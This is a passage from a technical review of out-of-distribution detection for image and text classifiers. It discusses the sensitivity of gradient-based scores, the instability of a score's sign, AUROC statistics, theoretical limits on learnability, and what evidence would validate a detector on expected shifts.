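ODIN reacted much more strongly to changes in brightness than the softmax score did, which is consistent with its sensitivity to new drawing styles on DomainNet. Park, Hong and colleagues consider this sensitivity useful because a hospital could use the warnings to adjust its X-ray machine. In a full-spectrum test, the same warnings would count as false alarms.

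### Whether sensitivity differs off the manifold

The most direct evidence for the second premise is that Novak and colleagues found networks to be less sensitive near training digits. The loss also curves more sharply on unfamiliar images, which supports the premise too. Very far from the data, however, a saturated softmax can make a network look insensitive.

The more basic objection is that training doesn't determine how a network behaves away from its data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show this with a generative model of clothing images. They trained one version in the usual way and trained another to also give handwritten digits a low probability. The two fitted new clothing images almost equally well, with average log-likelihoods of −1,550 and −1,562. But when the researchers used likelihood to detect digits, the first had an AUROC of 9.7% and the second 100%. The second version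 had trained on digits, so its score isn't a fair detection result, and the experiment measured probability rather than sensitivity. It still shows that two models can fit the training distribution about equally well and give opposite results on the same unfamiliar images.

A small error can cause such a reversal. Suppose the true distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and a model wrongly moves 1% of it to 10,000 other images. Each of those images then has a probability of 1 in a million, while each real one has 0.99 in a million. The average log-likelihood of the real images falls by only 0.01. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think such errors explain why models like Glow give house numbers high likelihoods. This explanation competes with the narrow-peak explanation of Kamkari and colleagues, though both rely on the unfamiliar images filling a much smaller volume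 than the familiar ones.

### Whether the difference has a stable sign

Some of the conflicting signs are harmless because they follow from the choice of target or temperature. A designer can predict these effects and choose the sign to match.

The conflicts are more serious when one score, with its sign fixed, works on some data and fails on other data. GradNorm detected far-OOD images well for ImageNet but was close to chance for CIFAR-10, and approximate mass fell far below chance when CIFAR-10 and house numbers swapped roles. The conflict between ODIN and PRO also remains partly unexplained.

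The attribute-shift experiments suggest one reason for such reversals. As the faces became younger, their features moved towards the boundary between the two classes and the classifier became less confident. The features of later reviews moved away from the boundary, and the classifier became more confident. The softmax score therefore had an AUROC of 80.7% for the youngest faces but only 38.9% for the latest reviews. Reversing the score's sign would raise the AUROC for the reviews to 61.1% but lower it for the faces to 19.3%.

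Conversely, the Mahalanobis detector could detect the reviews, which moved away from the training features, but not the faces, which moved between the two classes. Park, Hong and colleagues retrained the classifiers with a loss that pushes the classes apart and keeps the features from duplicating one another. This raised the detector's AUROC for one-year-olds from 51.2% to 90.3% and left the result for 2014 reviews almost unchanged. However, the method isn't post hoc, and it changes a distance-based score rather than a gradient-based one.

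A detector could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores instead of choosing a sign. This loses some accuracy when the sign is stable. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution, and those of unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution shifted by one standard deviation. At a 5% false alarm rate, a detector that flags only extreme scores in the direction of the shift catches 26% of the unfamiliar inputs, while one that flags both extremes catches 17%.

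### Averages and single inputs

The same example shows why a clear difference in averages may not help with a single input. If two equally wide normal distributions have means $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $d=1$ the AUROC is 76%, the same as the softmax score's near-OOD result on ImageNet. In the example, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would also accept 74% of unfamiliar ones.

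Averaging over many inputs makes the difference much easier to detect. The average of 100 independent scores varies only a tenth as much as a single score, so the same shift of one standard deviation becomes ten standard errors. Even the slightly brighter X-rays, for which ODIN's AUROC was only 54.9%, would differ from ordinary ones by about 3.5 standard errors in a batch of 400, if their scores followed this model. A hospital could therefore notice that its machine had changed even though it couldn't reliably flag any one image. Averaging doesn't help when a classifier must decide whether to answer for one patient, because it has only one image to score.

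Average gradient norms and whole-dataset Hessians are thus weak evidence that a detector will work on individual inputs. On CIFAR-100, for example, the loss was much more sharply curved for near-OOD datasets than for familiar data, yet FOLD was slightly worse than the softmax score at detecting individual CIFAR-10 images. FOLD's measure of curvature takes less compute than the full Hessian, so another curvature score might still work better on single images.

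### Why no score detects every other distribution

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove a limit that applies to any score computed from one input at a time, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution $P$. They assume that, for some set of score values with positive probability under $P$, knowing the score still leaves more than one input possible under $P$. Another distribution $Q$ then exists for which a detector using the score flags the same share of inputs as it does for $P$ at every threshold, so its AUROC for distinguishing $Q$ from $P$ is 50%.

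For example, let $P$ be a normal distribution in two dimensions, centred on the origin and equally wide in every direction. Its density depends only on the distance from the origin. If we take samples from $P$ and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever it differs from the sign of the first, all the points end up in two of the four quadrants. Their distances from the origin haven't changed, so a detector based on density can't distinguish the altered samples from the originals.

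The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because its proof uses a $Q$ that produces only inputs that $P$ could also produce. For example, a detector that gives mirror images the same score can't recognise a stream of photographs in which every dog faces left, but none of those photographs is a problem for the classifier. The theorem shows that "any other distribution" is too broad a target for detection, but it doesn't show that foxes are undetectable.

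### When detection is learnable

A separate question in learning theory is whether an algorithm that sees only ID examples can find a good detector. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) compares this to learning a concept from positive examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible within its class of classifiers as the number of training examples grows. The same rate must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given family.

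Their first main result is that detection is not learnable under three conditions. The share of OOD inputs at deployment is unknown, and the ID and OOD distributions overlap for at least one pair in the family. For that pair, the class also contains classifiers with ID error arbitrarily close to zero and others with OOD error arbitrarily close to zero.

Whether a detector should accept or reject inputs in a region can depend on what share of all inputs are OOD, which it can't learn from the ID training data. Suppose 20% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs fall in the same region, and the detector must accept or reject the whole region. If 10% of all inputs are OOD, accepting the region causes errors on 5% of all inputs and rejecting it causes errors on 18%. If half are OOD, accepting causes errors on 25% and rejecting on 10%.

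Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for the family of all non-overlapping pairs under three conditions:

- For every input, the class contains a classifier that labels it OOD.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that it can split into ID and OOD in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier in the class can accept.

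The third condition fails if only finitely many inputs exist. Fang and colleagues show that large enough fully connected networks, including those with softmax or energy scores, can then learn to detect OOD inputs. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images, so this guarantee has little practical value.

Measuring success by AUROC doesn't remove the difficulty. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that, for any input, the class of scores contains one that ranks it below all others. Under this assumption, if the comparisons between pairs of inputs have a finite VC dimension $d$, detection is not learnable over all non-overlapping pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data once there are at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs. Even if $d$ is a trillion,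 this threshold is only about $10^{15}$ inputs, far fewer than the number of possible small colour images.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They also consider a weaker requirement that lets the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. The table gives their results for families of distributions.

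| Assumption about every pair | Learnable if the number of examples may vary | Learnable with one fixed number for the whole family |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Separated by more than a distance $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the ID regions have limited diameter |
| No overlap, and all ID densities (or all OOD densities) change smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ID regions have limited diameter |
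| No overlap, and convex ID regions | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, convex ID regions and an ID density | Yes | No |

The smoothness condition, Hölder continuity, limits how much the density can differ between nearby inputs, and the same limit applies to the whole family. The result for separated distributions uses a rule that accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. This is a nearest-neighbour detector and uses no gradients.

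Foxes and dogs may well satisfy the separation condition in pixel space for a tiny $\tau$. But unless the training set were astronomically large, almost no new photograph of a dog would lie within that distance of a training photograph, so the rule would reject nearly all of them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the separation may be more realistic in the feature space of a suitably trained network. That requires features that distinguish foxes from dogs, which training on the known classes doesn't guarantee. Fang and colleagues likewise describe the feasibility of near-OOD detection as an open question.

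### Detection on expected shifts

Defenders of these detectors can reply that a deployed system only needs to detect the shifts it is likely to encounter, not recognise every possible distribution. Seleznova and colleagues describe the practical goal as finding inputs on which the model is likely to fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have favourable properties.

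This reply is consistent with the theory. Fang and colleagues prove that, with finitely many ID distributions and a bounded input space, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each ID distribution and any tolerance, a single classifier comes within that tolerance of the lowest possible error on the ID data and on every OOD distribution paired with it. A short list of distinct shifts can meet this condition even though the family of all shifts can't.

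To support the claim for a particular system, its developers would first have to say which shifts they expect and which of those the detector should accept. A hospital might want to flag X-rays that show an unknown disease or come from a badly adjusted machine, but accept those from a new model of scanner. Benchmark averages can't settle which shifts to accept, because attribute-shift tests count some flags as correct that full-spectrum tests count as errors.

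The developers would then need test images from each expected shift, separate from those used to choose the layer, the step size or the sign of the score. They should include near-OOD images and altered images of known classes, fix the threshold in advance, and report missed inputs and false alarms separately for each shift. Results from several training runs would show whether the sign is stable. A gradient-based score should also beat the softmax score and nearest neighbours on the same network, since neither needs gradients.

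To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of the images from one shift, the developers would need at least 59 independent images, and the detector would have to flag all of them. If the aim is to prevent errors, they would also have to measure the classifier's error rate on the images the detector accepts. This evidence would not cover an adaptive attack, because an attacker can search for inputs outside any list of expected shifts.
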